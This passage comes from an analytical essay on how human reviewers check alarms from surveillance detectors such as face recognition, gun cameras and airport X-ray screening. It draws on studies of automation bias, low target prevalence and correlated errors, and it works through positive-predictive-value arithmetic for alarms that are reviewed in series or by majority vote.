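The effect extends to video. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013), a trade-press version of a university announcement, describes a simulation in which people watched several surveillance cameras for two hours. They missed about 45% of threats when there were two and 25% when there were 25. Many of the missed events were blatant, such as someone brandishing a knife. Mitroff and Biggs studied even rarer threats in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, using millions of rounds of a smartphone game in which players screen luggage. They reported that players were very poor at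 finding the rarest items. Players of a free game presumably try less hard than airport staff, but few laboratories could run enough trials to study items that rare.

A reviewer who sees only alarms is in a better position than these observers, because the detector has already removed most of the harmless cases. For that reviewer, the prevalence of real threats equals the PPV. In the example of a million passers-by, that is about 4%, within the range of 2% to 5% that most experiments on rare targets have used. In the school's test it was 48%, and people usually miss relatively few targets at that prevalence. If only one gun alarm in a thousand is correct, the prevalence is 0.1%, which very few experiments have examined.

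The cry-wolf effect is hard to separate from the low-prevalence effect in people who review alarms, because both make them less likely to call something a threat. The screeners who ignored half of the true alarms on difficult targets may have distrusted the software or just expected most bags to be harmless.

Laboratory results could also exaggerate the problem. In the combined studies, the criterion moved much further when people learned after every picture whether they had been right. Real reviewers seldom get this feedback, which mostly confirms that there was nothing to find when targets are rare. In some classification tasks without feedback, people broaden their idea of a threat as real ones become rarer. A reviewer who hasn't seen a gun for months might therefore start confirming umbrellas as threats. In visual search, however, Caruso and colleagues note that withholding feedback has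 generally weakened the low-prevalence effect without reversing it.

### How unreliable can an alarm be and still help?

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled 35 data points from 20 studies to look for the level of reliability below which an imperfect aid does more harm than good. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*, put this threshold at about 75%, or a d′ of 1.35. Below it, people may keep using the aid even though they would do better to ignore it.

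This figure is easy to misapply to surveillance. A d′ of 1.35 corresponds to 75% correct judgments only when threats and harmless cases are equally common and the aid recognizes both equally well. When threats are as rare as in the face example, a system can easily reach 75% correct or a d′ of 1.35 even though 96% of its alarms are false. Hügli and colleagues concluded that d′ and PPV together describe an alarm system better than accuracy does, and they recommended giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond whenever the PPV is below 0.5.

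An unreliable aid can do damage because people are not very good at judging how much it is worth. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) had 80 students decide from the length of a bar whether a product was faulty. Half of them had an aid that was better at the task than they were, with red and green cues that were correct 90% of the time. The other half had a worse aid, correct 70% of the time. The students made too little use of the good aid but still followed the bad one to some extent. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right improved their use of the good aid but did not stop them from using the bad one. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat the task as teamwork and let the machine decide some cases regardless of how accurate it is.

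In the experiment with blurred digits, too, the students would have done better by obeying the cues. In the groups with the more accurate cues, obeying every cue would have given a d′ of about 3.0. The students, who could also examine the pictures, reached only 2.1 in the first assisted round and 2.4 in the second. A person who checks a machine can therefore make the result worse, at least when the machine is more accurate than the person. The machine was more accurate with the blurred digits, but it may not be with gun cameras, where a person can often recognize a drill that the software has wrongly flagged.

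### What happens outside the laboratory

Wickens and Colcombe also present evidence that accepting more false alarms can help. Student pilots flew a simple simulated course while a traffic display alerted them to other aircraft that might come too close. In the first experiment, the alert missed ten conflicts and raised ten false alarms. In the second, the researchers lowered its threshold, so it missed only four conflicts but raised 16 false alarms. The pilots complied less with the alerts, as Meyer's theory predicts, but they flew better and judged conflicts more accurately. Because the alert missed so few conflicts, they could presumably stop watching the traffic display while the alert was silent.

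This result conflicts with the joystick experiment, in which false alarms harmed both tasks. The results probably differ because the pilots had far fewer false alarms. Lowering the threshold reduced the PPV of their alerts only from 78% to 72%, while the students with the joystick had a PPV of 56% and an alarm in nine trials out of ten. A modest number of extra false alarms may be acceptable if it means fewer misses, but it doesn't follow that a thousand false alarms for every real gun would be.

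In 2009, Wickens and another group of colleagues examined 495 alerts that had warned air traffic controllers on the job of possible conflicts between aircraft. About 45% were false. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded to them late. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came.

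That is probably the best evidence against a general cry-wolf effect, but controllers have an advantage that most reviewers of surveillance alarms lack. They follow the aircraft on their screens continuously, so they can check an alert against what they already know. An analyst who receives a gun alarm from a school hundreds of miles away knows nothing about the scene until the picture arrives. More than half of the controllers' alerts were also true, which would be exceptional for a gun-detection camera in everyday use.

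Hospital monitors are closer to that situation, because they sound constantly and nurses are often outside the patient's room. A 2015 study by Christopher Bonafide and colleagues used video recordings of 36 nurses at a children's hospital. About 87% of the alarms about patients' condition required no action in the intensive care unit, and 99% required none on an ordinary ward. The more of these alarms a nurse had been exposed to in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to a new one. This fits the cry-wolf effect, but the researchers did not control how many alarms each nurse received, and a nurse whose patients set off many alarms may just have been busier. Slower responses also don't prove that patients were harmed.

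A gun-alarm analyst can check an alarm by looking at a screen, whereas a nurse has to walk to the bedside, so analysts have less reason to put off the check. If false alarms affect them, they are more likely to rush the check, or to demand a clearer picture before approving an alarm, than to delay looking.

### When ignoring an alarm is reasonable

A reviewer who becomes harder to convince as the PPV falls may be reasoning correctly. Let R be the strength of the picture as evidence, meaning how many times more likely it would be to look like this if the threat were real than if it were not. The reviewer should pass the alarm on if

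R × PPV / (1 − PPV) > harm of a mistaken response / benefit of catching a real threat

Suppose first that the harm and the benefit are equal. With the school's PPV of 48%, R needs to be only slightly above 1, so even slight evidence of a gun in the picture is enough. With the face system's PPV of 4.3%, R must exceed 22. The same blurred image would therefore justify acting on the school's alarm but not on the face system's. A reviewer who applied one standard to both would either miss too many threats or stop too many harmless people.

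The formula also shows when dismissing an alarm is a mistake. Suppose that one of the screeners who saw a PPV of 0.3 misses half of the difficult bombs by eye but never mistakes a harmless bag for a dangerous one. Out of 100 alarms, 30 are true, and 15 of those bags look harmless to the screener, as do all 70 harmless ones. An alarm on a bag that looks harmless therefore still has a 15 in 85 chance of being true, or about 18%. At a checkpoint, that risk easily justifies a search of a few minutes. But in an experiment that deducts ten points for either kind of error, as the one with the digits did, participants would score better on average by dismissing such an alarm. Some of the neglect that researchers observe may thus be a reasonable response to the rules of an experiment, though it would be dangerous at a checkpoint.

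This reasoning applies only to a reviewer who has looked at the picture. Dismissing alarms without looking is harder to defend, but sometimes unavoidable. If 60 alarms arrive each hour and a proper check takes two minutes, one reviewer can examine only 30 of them, however conscientious they are. Choosing which alarms to check by their scores, or by how much harm a miss would do, is better than rushing through all 60. Some police officers have switched off license plate alerts because there were so many, but this also gets rid of the true ones.

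The people who review alarms and the people they protect also have different interests. Every false alarm takes up a screener's time and attention, while passengers would suffer most of the harm from a missed bomb. A screener who neglects enough alarms to make a shift tolerable may therefore put passengers at far too much risk.

Reviewers also have few chances to find out that they have become too skeptical. When an operator wrongly dismisses a true face match, it is logged as a false alarm. The detector then looks less reliable than it is, which makes the next true match easier to dismiss.

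## Why do reviewers approve alarms that are wrong?

Reviewers sometimes approve alarms about harmless people, although a reviewer who has seen hundreds of false alarms has good reason to doubt the next one. In some cases, the picture itself contains evidence against the alarm. At the school, the reviewer mistook a cordless drill for a pistol. The poor light was part of the reason, and the box that the software had drawn around the drill may have contributed too.

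### The two errors of automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because no alarm came, as when a guard overlooks a gun in plain view that the camera system didn't flag. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong alarm despite evidence against it.

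In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) showed that people with a computer aid can miss events it fails to announce and follow its advice when it is wrong. Eighty students did a simulated flight task in which they had to watch gauges and respond to certain events. Half had a computer aid that announced the events and recommended what to do. The aid occasionally failed, but the gauges were always correct and in view. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, the students followed it about 65% of the time. This last figure has no comparison group, because students without the aid received no wrong advice.

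Parasuraman and Manzey's review of such experiments, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), attributes both errors mainly to reduced attention. People with several things to do give less attention to whatever the machine seems to be handling, especially if it has been reliable. They may then never look at the evidence that contradicts the machine, or look at it without taking it in. The review reports the bias in experts as well as novices, and concludes that training and instructions don't prevent it.

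A reviewer checking a gun alarm is less able to skip the evidence than a student with a panel of gauges, because the alarm and the evidence appear in the same picture. The greater danger is probably that the reviewer looks at the picture without taking it in, especially if it is hard to read.

### Why faces are a hard case

Matching two photographs of a stranger is much harder than recognizing a friend in a bad photograph, though people who can do one may easily assume they can do the other. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, cite error rates of up to 20% even for good digital photographs with similar lighting, expressions and poses. Doing the task for a living doesn't necessarily help. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) had passport officers compare photographs with people standing in front of them.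 The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. In a second test, they were no more accurate than students.

Face-matching software can make the reviewer's task harder still. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) recreated an Australian check for passport fraud. The software compares an applicant's photograph with more than a million others and shows an officer the eight closest matches, in case the applicant already has a passport under another name. The researchers put an earlier photograph of the applicant into half of the lists. Participants had 18 seconds to find it or decide that it wasn't there.

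Ordinary passport officers and untrained participants both gave the right answer for 48% of the lists, although the officers checked about 60 such lists a day in their jobs. Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%. Seven specialist examiners scored 69%. The officers' accuracy was unrelated to their years of service, but individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

The two photographs of each adult applicant were taken almost ten years apart on average, which made true matches hard to find. But the age gap can't explain why people so often picked someone from a list that didn't include the applicant. White and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the software, which searches a huge database for the faces most easily confused with the applicant's. Participants were also slightly less accurate with white applicants than with others, contrary to the usual finding that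 people of another race are harder to match. The researchers suggest that the software had more white faces to choose from and so found closer lookalikes.

The same selection happens on the street. Passers-by who don't resemble anyone on the watchlist don't set off an alarm, so the false alarms that reach the operator mostly show people who look like a wanted person. Raising the threshold reduces the number of false alarms, but the closest lookalikes still set them off. This must also be true of guns to some extent, since a reviewer is more likely to receive a picture of a drill than of an object that looks nothing like a gun.

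The test was artificial in that applicants appeared in half of the lists, while one estimate puts passport fraud at 1 in 400 applications. Officers who rarely see a true match might pick fewer wrong faces than the officers in the test did, but miss more of the right ones.

### What a displayed match does to judgment

In *AI, Meet Human*, Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024) use the term "human oversight" for an arrangement in which the machine judges first and a person then accepts or rejects its answer. Knowing the machine's answer can affect how the person sees the evidence.

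Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured the effect by analyzing 343 volunteers' answers about 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw the pairs without labels, while the others saw each pair labeled "same person" or "different people", supposedly by a computer or by another human. Half of the volunteers in each labeled group saw a given pair with one label and the rest saw it with the other, regardless of whether the faces matched.

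| Label on the pair | Two different people judged "same" | One person judged "same" |
|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| No label | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The volunteers' ability to tell matching pairs from others (d′) did not measurably change, but their criterion shifted, so that they demanded less evidence for the answer on the label. They evidently kept looking at the faces but interpreted what they saw differently. Fysh and Bindemann had earlier found that people followed a fictitious algorithm's labels even when told to ignore them, and had suggested that the labels drew attention away from the faces, which should have lowered d′ here.

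Labels from a human had the same effect as labels from a computer, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify a person (18%) than a computer's (8%). So the effect doesn't depend on trusting computers more than people. A colleague's identification might influence an operator as much as a computer's.

Leaning toward a label is reasonable if the label is usually right, and the volunteers had no way of knowing that these labels were worthless. But somebody who reviews only alarms sees the label "match" or "gun" on every picture, so they can't use it to tell one alarm from another. The PPV already takes the label into account, so an operator who knows that 4% of alarms are correct and then gives extra weight to the word "match" is counting the same evidence twice.

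This double counting could matter in practice. If operators behaved like the volunteers, a "same person" label would produce about 60 more wrong approvals per 1,000 false alarms than no label. It would hardly increase correct approvals. The figure is only a rough guide because the pairs were deliberately difficult. The evidence is also stronger for a difference between the two labels than for a difference between either label and none.

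In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 participants saw 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. They gave their own answer for each pair, then saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system and could change theirs. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

The system's advice raised average accuracy from 65% to 79%, still well below what the participants would have achieved by copying every answer. They overruled it often when it was right, but they also gave up correct answers when it was wrong. How sure they had been made a large difference:

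| First answer | Switched to the system's answer when it was right | Switched to the system's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Guess" | 30% | 33% |
| "Probably" | 16% | 15% |
| "Definitely" | 7% | 7% |

These are shares of all answers at each level of confidence, including those that already agreed with the system. They suggest that people gave way because they were unsure, and had little sense of when the system was mistaken. Giving way still helped them overall, with 1,513 switches to a right answer and only 138 to a wrong one, because the system was right in 12 cases out of 13. Giving way when unsure would be a very bad policy in the example of a million passers-by, where about 22 out of 23 alarms are wrong.

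Participants changed their answers more often when they had seen the faces for only two seconds, but Hua and colleagues found no clear evidence that the shorter viewing time made them accept more of the system's errors. The experiment included only two system errors at each viewing time, so it could easily have missed such an effect.

A system can also display its similarity score, which might warn a reviewer about doubtful matches. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) compared showing the score with showing only a "match" or "mismatch" label. They used 160 pairs of faces, of which only 16 showed different people. One group of Londoners saw the scores and another saw only the labels. Both groups improved by about the same amount. But people who saw the scores adjusted their confidence less when a score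 was close to the threshold, while the other group adjusted theirs equally for doubtful and clear pairs. The group without scores was also more inclined to answer "match".

Mueller and colleagues conclude that a bare decision biases people toward "match". Their own follow-up experiment casts some doubt on this. 

A third group of 111 people, who judged the same pairs without any system, leaned toward answering "match" about as much as the group that saw only the system's decisions. Nine tenths of the pairs did match, so people may have come to favor that answer without the system's influence, and seeing the scores may have reduced this tendency.

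### Who pays for the mistake

Reviewers may also approve doubtful alarms because doing so is safer for them. If a reviewer dismisses a gun alarm and a shooting follows, investigators will find the dismissed alarm and see who dismissed it. If the reviewer approves a false alarm and the police find a student holding a drill, the reviewer can say that it was right to check, though the student suffers most of the harm. The reviewer can also reason that somebody else, such as a dispatcher or an officer, will catch the mistake.

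For the face system, if a miss and a mistaken response are equally harmful, a reviewer should approve an alarm only when the picture favors a real threat by a factor of at least 22. Suppose the reviewer feels the full harm of a miss but only a fiftieth of the harm that a mistaken response does to a stranger. The required factor then falls to about 0.44, and it would be rational for the reviewer, given what they stand to lose, to approve even some pictures that point toward innocence.

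Other incentives push reviewers to reject alarms. A monitoring company that keeps sending police to harmless students may lose its customers, and officers soon complain about wasted trips. A reviewer's employer may count false approvals but have no way to count the threats the reviewer missed. Which pressure is stronger presumably varies between workplaces.

The experiments on face matching provide little evidence about how the consequences of errors affect reviewers' decisions. Mueller and colleagues did not vary the rewards and penalties for different errors, and they doubt that small cash payments in a laboratory could imitate the consequences of a mistake in national security. They suggest that border officials who know how serious it is to miss a false passport might be less inclined to accept a match. With a watchlist alarm, the same fear of a miss would make an operator more inclined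 to accept a match, because a match there indicates a threat.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation errors when held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This supports the idea that incentives matter, but it also suggests that the problem is holding reviewers accountable for only one kind of error. A reviewer who is accountable for false approvals as well as missed threats has a reason to examine the picture carefully.

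### Evidence against general deference

People who accept some wrong answers from a machine also reject many right ones. Hua's participants scored below the 92.3% they would have reached by always deferring to the machine. Mueller's system made no errors on the pairs in the experiment, and participants knew it had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. Even so, none of them matched its perfect score.

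Expertise can help reviewers avoid approving wrong matches. The specialist examiners in the passport test missed as many true matches as everyone else, but they picked the wrong face much less often. White and colleagues can't say whether this advantage came from training, feedback, working alongside other specialists or natural ability. The test included only seven examiners, so the size of the advantage is also uncertain.

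Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, compared 30 airport screeners with 30 students who looked for guns and knives in X-ray images. Half of each group could use an aid that never missed a weapon but sometimes raised a false alarm or marked the wrong object. The screeners performed far better, with a detection sensitivity (d′) of about 2.3 against the students' 1.3. The aid improved the students' performance but made no detectable difference to the screeners'.

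The screeners called the bag dangerous after 76% of the aid's alarms, compared with 58% for the students. The researchers had expected the students to comply more. They note that 76% is very close to the aid's reliability of 75%, and suggest that experienced screeners are better at estimating how far to trust it.

A simpler explanation is that the screeners may have agreed with the aid more often because they could see the weapons for themselves. The researchers counted a screener as compliant whenever the screener called a bag dangerous after an alarm, whether or not the alarm had influenced the decision. A screener who ignored the aid but recognized every weapon would have counted as complying with every correct alarm. High compliance is a sign of automation bias only if people also approve the alarms that are wrong.

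*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands on deference to algorithms in public administration. Participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that could cast doubt on it. They didn't follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments. In the second, with 904 participants, they were more likely to follow advice that fitted stereotypes about an ethnic group, regardless of its source, which the researchers call selective adherence.

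The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused parents of benefits fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but officials may instead have already been less prone to the bias. The evidence for selective adherence is therefore weaker for officials than for other people.

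These results conflict less with the face experiments than they seem to. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence that people give a machine more weight than a human expert, and Howard and colleagues also found no difference between the two sources. Both findings are compatible with people giving too much weight to advice in general. An innocent person whom an operator wrongly identifies is no better off if the operator would have believed a colleague too.

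If selective adherence carries over to surveillance, reviewers would approve false alarms more readily when the flagged person fits their idea of a criminal. Their errors would then affect some groups more than others, even if the software had the same error rate for every group.

### How the same reviewer can ignore and over-accept alarms

Suppose an operator reviews the 45 true and 1,000 false alarms from the million passers-by and approves 25 of the true ones and 50 of the false ones. The operator has dismissed 93% of all alarms and seems very skeptical, perhaps because of the cry-wolf effect, yet two thirds of the approved alarms are wrong. When the PPV is low, an operator can dismiss almost half of the real threats and still send colleagues mainly after innocent people.

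The pictures that lead operators to dismiss true matches tend to differ from those that lead them to approve false alarms. A strict operator may dismiss a true match in a blurred picture but still approve a false alarm that shows a close lookalike. Howard and colleagues warn that people and algorithms may rely on similar facial features, in which case the faces that fool the software are also likely to fool the person who checks its alarms.

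A label can influence the decision more when the picture is more ambiguous. In Howard's experiment, d′ was about 1.4, and changing the label from "different people" to "same person" moved the criterion by 0.22 standard deviations. At that d′, the shift would increase wrong approvals from about 17% to 23%. With much clearer pictures and a d′ of 3.6, the same shift would increase them only from about 1.9% to 3.2%. Consistent with this, *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that people followed the algorithm more when masks covered part of the faces.

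A heavy workload could lead reviewers to approve more false alarms or dismiss more real ones. A reviewer without time to examine a picture has to rely on a default, which may be to dismiss the alarm if most alarms are false, or to approve it if they would lose their job for missing a real threat. An expert can examine more pictures properly in the same time, so they need the default less often. But the specialist examiners still got 31% of the passport lists wrong, and someone watching a live camera would usually have a worse picture than a passport photograph.

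## How many false alarms can a human check remove, and at what cost?

Officers approach a person only if the detector raises an alarm and the reviewer approves it, so the detector and reviewer work like two filters in series.

In the example of a million passers-by, 50 of them wanted, the face system raised 45 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Suppose an operator approves 90% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones. That leaves about 40 true and 100 false alarms, which raises the PPV from 4% to about 29%, so about seven in ten of the people officers approach are still innocent. The operator keeps officers from stopping some 900 innocent people but also lets four or five wanted people go, which reduces the share of wanted people found from 90% to 81%.

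The formula for PPV needs two more terms to cover this. As before, b is the base rate, h the detector's hit rate and f its false-positive rate. Let t be the share of true alarms that the reviewer approves and u the share of false ones:

PPV after review = (b × h × t) / (b × h × t + (1 − b) × f × u)

Together, the detector and operator have a hit rate of h × t and a false-positive rate of f × u. Review multiplies the odds that an alarm is correct by t/u, which is 9 here, so the odds improve from about 1:22 to about 1:2.5. The operator's mistakes about harmless people matter most, as the detector's do. An operator who approved every true alarm and 10% of the false ones would raise the PPV only to 31%. For half of the approved alarms to be correct, the operator in the example could approve at most about 4% of the false ones.

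Doctors do something similar when they use a second test to confirm a first. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) calls this the AND rule, or "believe the negative", because one negative result is enough to clear the patient. The paper notes that the rule usually raises the PPV. A human check lowers it if the reviewer approves a larger share of false alarms than of true ones, which could happen if the wanted people appear in blurred pictures and the innocent lookalikes in sharp ones.

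### Why a second filter catches less than expected

The formula works only if t and u describe how the reviewer handles actual alarms. Suppose the police test the operator on randomly chosen passers-by, each paired with a face from the watchlist, and the operator wrongly approves 1% of the pairs. In actual alarms the software selects lookalikes, as it did in the passport test, so the operator may well approve 10% of the 1,000 false alarms. That would let 100 through, rather than the ten expected from the 1% rate.

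Multiplying the two error rates is correct only if the errors are independent, meaning that the reviewer is no more likely to misjudge a harmless case that the detector wrongly flagged than any other. If f and g are the detector's and the reviewer's error rates on all harmless cases, the share that both get wrong is f × g + c, where c is the covariance. It measures how far the errors tend to coincide and is zero when they are independent. The same tendency helps with real threats, because one that is easy for the software to detect, such as a gun in plain view, is also easy for the reviewer. The reviewer therefore dismisses fewer true alarms than independence would predict.

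Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, tested how much it matters whether a person and an alarm use the same information. People monitored a system for faults with the help of an automatic alarm while also doing a tracking task. Their information was separate from the alarm's, partly shared with it or identical to it. The more information they shared, the worse the person and the alarm together were at telling faults from normal states, and the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks. Elvers and Elrif thought the conditions with more shared information were probably closer to real life. Those conditions are also closer to a monitoring room, where the analyst judges the same picture as the software.

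### What 33,819 X-ray images show

Real decisions from airport checkpoints give an idea of how often inspectors and a detection model are wrong about the same image. In *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), some of them at a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security, collected 33,819 X-ray images of bags, along with the decisions of more than 100 inspectors. They also had a detection model classify each image, and an expert then judged whether the inspectors and the model had been right.

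| | Contraband | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Machine and inspector both rejected the bag | 7,448 | 479 |
| Only the machine rejected it | 840 | 4,473 |
| Only the inspector rejected it | 339 | 745 |
| Both cleared it | none listed | 19,495 |
| Total | 8,627 | 25,192 |

The machine rejected 4,952 harmless bags, and the inspectors rejected 1,224, or 4.9% of all the harmless ones. If their errors had been independent, the inspectors would have rejected 4.9% of the machine's 4,952 false alarms, or about 241. They rejected 479, about twice as many. The correlation between their errors is weak, at about 0.11, but it doubles the number of shared mistakes because the inspectors made so few mistakes overall.

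The inspectors probably weren't copying the model, because they made their decisions at working checkpoints and the researchers seem to have run it on the stored images afterwards. But the paper doesn't say whether the inspectors saw any automatic output at the time. If they saw none, the overlap comes from the bags themselves, some of which look suspicious to people and also trigger the model. An inspector who sees the model's output first might share even more of its errors.

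The expert's labels are a more serious weakness. If the expert mistook some contraband for harmless items, the machine and the inspector may both have been right about some bags listed in the table as shared mistakes. But the overlap would disappear only if the expert had mislabeled more than 300 of the 479, which seems unlikely.

The missing entry for contraband that both cleared is harder to believe. If the misses were independent, there would be about 38 such bags, based on the other three numbers in that column (339 × 840 / 7,448), and probably more if the same items are hard for both to see. Huang and colleagues report that one of their two methods finds 100% of the contraband. In that method, the machine's rejections are final and inspectors check only the bags it clears, so the figure is correct only if the machine and the inspectors never missed the same bag.

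Their other method is the series arrangement, in which inspectors check only the bags that the machine rejects. The table gives this result:

| | Share of contraband found | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 96.1% | 62.6% |
| Inspectors alone | 90.3% | 86.4% |
| Inspectors check the machine's alarms | 86.3% | 94.0% |

The 96.1% detection rate that Huang and colleagues report for the series arrangement can't be right, because they count as confirmed the 840 bags of contraband that the inspectors had cleared. Review removed nine tenths of the machine's false alarms, and the inspectors would have had 13,240 images to check instead of 33,819. But the machine and the inspectors together found less contraband than the inspectors did on their own.

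These inspectors approved 90% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones, almost the same rates as the imaginary face operator. Their PPV after review was 94%, compared with 29% for the face operator, mainly because about a quarter of the bags held contraband, most of it power banks. If only one bag in 1,000 had held any, the same machine and inspectors would have reached a PPV of about 4%. The inspectors would probably also have missed more of the contraband, since people tend to overlook rare items.

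### When acting on an alarm is justified

Whether a PPV of 29% is good enough depends on what officers do with the alarm. The earlier comparison of benefit and harm, p × M > (1 − p) × W, can be rearranged into a minimum probability. Here p is the probability that the alarm is true, M the harm of failing to act on a true one and W the harm of wrongly acting on a false one. Acting is justified when

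p > W / (W + M)

If a miss is four times as harmful as a mistaken response, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) applies the rule in reverse, using the threshold to work out how harmful a person considers a miss. A man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower, treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A police force that stops people on alarms with a PPV of 29% treats a missed suspect as at least about two and a half times as bad as stopping an innocent person.

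Different responses to the same alarm need different thresholds. Suppose that missing a wanted person is ten times as harmful as questioning an innocent one, and that an armed stop of an innocent person is five times as harmful as questioning them. Questioning is then justified when the probability that the alarm is correct is above about 9%, and an armed stop when it is above about 33%. At 29%, officers would be justified in questioning the person but not in making an armed stop.

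The rule also shows when it is better to act on every alarm than to let a reviewer dismiss some. The face operator dismissed about 900 false alarms and four or five true ones, so a dismissed alarm had a 0.5% chance of being true. Skipping the review would be better if a miss were more than 200 times as harmful as a mistaken stop. The X-ray inspectors dismissed 5,313 alarms, of which 840, or about 16%, were true, so searching every flagged bag would be better if a miss were more than about five times as harmful as an unnecessary search. A missed bomb is obviously that harmful, but a missed cigarette lighter may not be.

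A reviewer can also be more or less strict. When Sterchi and colleagues told airport screeners to clear a bag only if they recognized every object in it as harmless, the screeners who changed their behavior found 90% of the familiar prohibited items instead of 79%. They also wrongly rejected 25% of harmless bags instead of 9%, and their correct decisions about harmless bags took an average of 11.2 seconds instead of 6.8. If a face operator made the same change, they would approve about 40 true alarms and 250 false ones, instead of about 36 and 90. That would mean about 32 more mistaken stops for each additional wanted person identified.

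People don't seem to find the best level of strictness on their own. In Meyer and Ballas's *Two-detector signal detection analysis of learning to use alarms*, participants used a gauge, and in some conditions also a warning, to decide whether a simulated system had broken down. Their responses were always less cautious than optimal. An employer who wants reviewers to apply a particular balance of harms therefore probably has to turn that balance into an instruction, as Sterchi and colleagues did.

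### How many alarms one person can check

The number of reviewers needed is at least the number of alarms per hour times the seconds per alarm, divided by 3,600. The Chinese inspectors handled one image every 21.2 seconds, which may include time spent waiting for bags. At that rate, one person can check about 170 alarms an hour.

If the million people walk past the face system in an eight-hour day, it raises about 131 alarms an hour. One operator who takes 21.2 seconds per alarm can check them all and would be busy 77% of the time. At 30 seconds each, the checks would take almost nine hours. Even the faster operator can't always look at an alarm immediately, because alarms don't arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and each check takes exactly 21.2 seconds, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 35 seconds, during which a passer-by at a normal pace walks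 about 50 meters.

When there isn't time to check everything, the result depends on what happens to the unchecked alarms. The table compares a fully reviewed system with one whose operator has time for only half of the alarms, and with one that has a higher threshold:

| | True alarms left | False alarms left | PPV | Wanted people found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator checks every alarm | 40 | 100 | 29% | 81% |
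| Checks half, dismisses the rest | 20 | 50 | 29% | 41% |
| Checks half, approves the rest | 43 | 550 | 7% | 86% |
| Higher threshold, checks every alarm | 33 | 10 | 77% | 67% |

The last row uses a higher threshold, at which the system raises only 37 true and 100 false alarms. This row is a little optimistic, because the remaining false alarms show closer lookalikes and the operator would probably approve more than 10% of them. Still, an overworked operator who dismisses unchecked alarms would find more wanted people at this threshold, even though the system misses more of them. An operator with time to check all 1,045 alarms would do better with the lower threshold.

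In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) showed mathematically that the best threshold for a detector alone is not the best one for a detector and a person together, and that designers should take the person's workload into account. A vendor who tunes a gun detector without knowing how many alarms the reviewers can handle is therefore likely to choose the wrong threshold.

In a study of checked baggage published by the National Academies Press, the US Transportation Security Administration estimated that each percentage point of its false alarm rate cost millions of dollars a year, mainly in staff time. Resolving false alarms may also take staff away from work that could detect other threats. The study could not determine how large this effect was because nobody had comprehensively collected or analyzed data from the screening machines.

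### When a second reviewer adds little

Some rules require two people to confirm an alarm. Suppose a second operator checks the roughly 140 face alarms the first approved, and also approves 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. This adds only about 13% to the work and leaves 36 true and 10 false alarms, for a PPV of 78%. Together, the software and the two operators would find 73% of the wanted people.

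But both the software and a colleague have already accepted the 100 false alarms that reach the second operator as matches. If the second operator approves half of them and 95% of the true matches, 38 true matches and 50 false alarms are left, and the PPV is only 43%. Knowing that a colleague has approved the match could make the second operator even more lenient, since labels that supposedly came from another person swayed volunteers as much as labels from a computer did.

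Another option is to let a majority decide. The National Research Council's *Alternative Approaches for the Reduction of False Alarms* (2013) gives the example of passing the same bag through a scanner several times, with a 90% chance of detecting a threat and a 20% chance of a false alarm on each pass. Requiring both of two scans to raise an alarm lowers the detection rate to 81% and the false alarm rate to 4%. Requiring two out of three gives 97.2% detection and 10.4% false alarms, both better than a single scan. By the same calculation, three face operators deciding by majority would leave about 44 true and 28 false alarms, a PPV of 61%.

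These figures assume that the scans are independent. The committee considers this reasonable because bumps on the conveyor belt shift the bag between passes, but that seems optimistic. The scanner estimates what material an object is made of, and a harmless object with the density of an explosive has that density from every angle, so rescanning it is likely to repeat the false alarm. Three operators who look at the same blurred face are likewise prone to making the same mistake.

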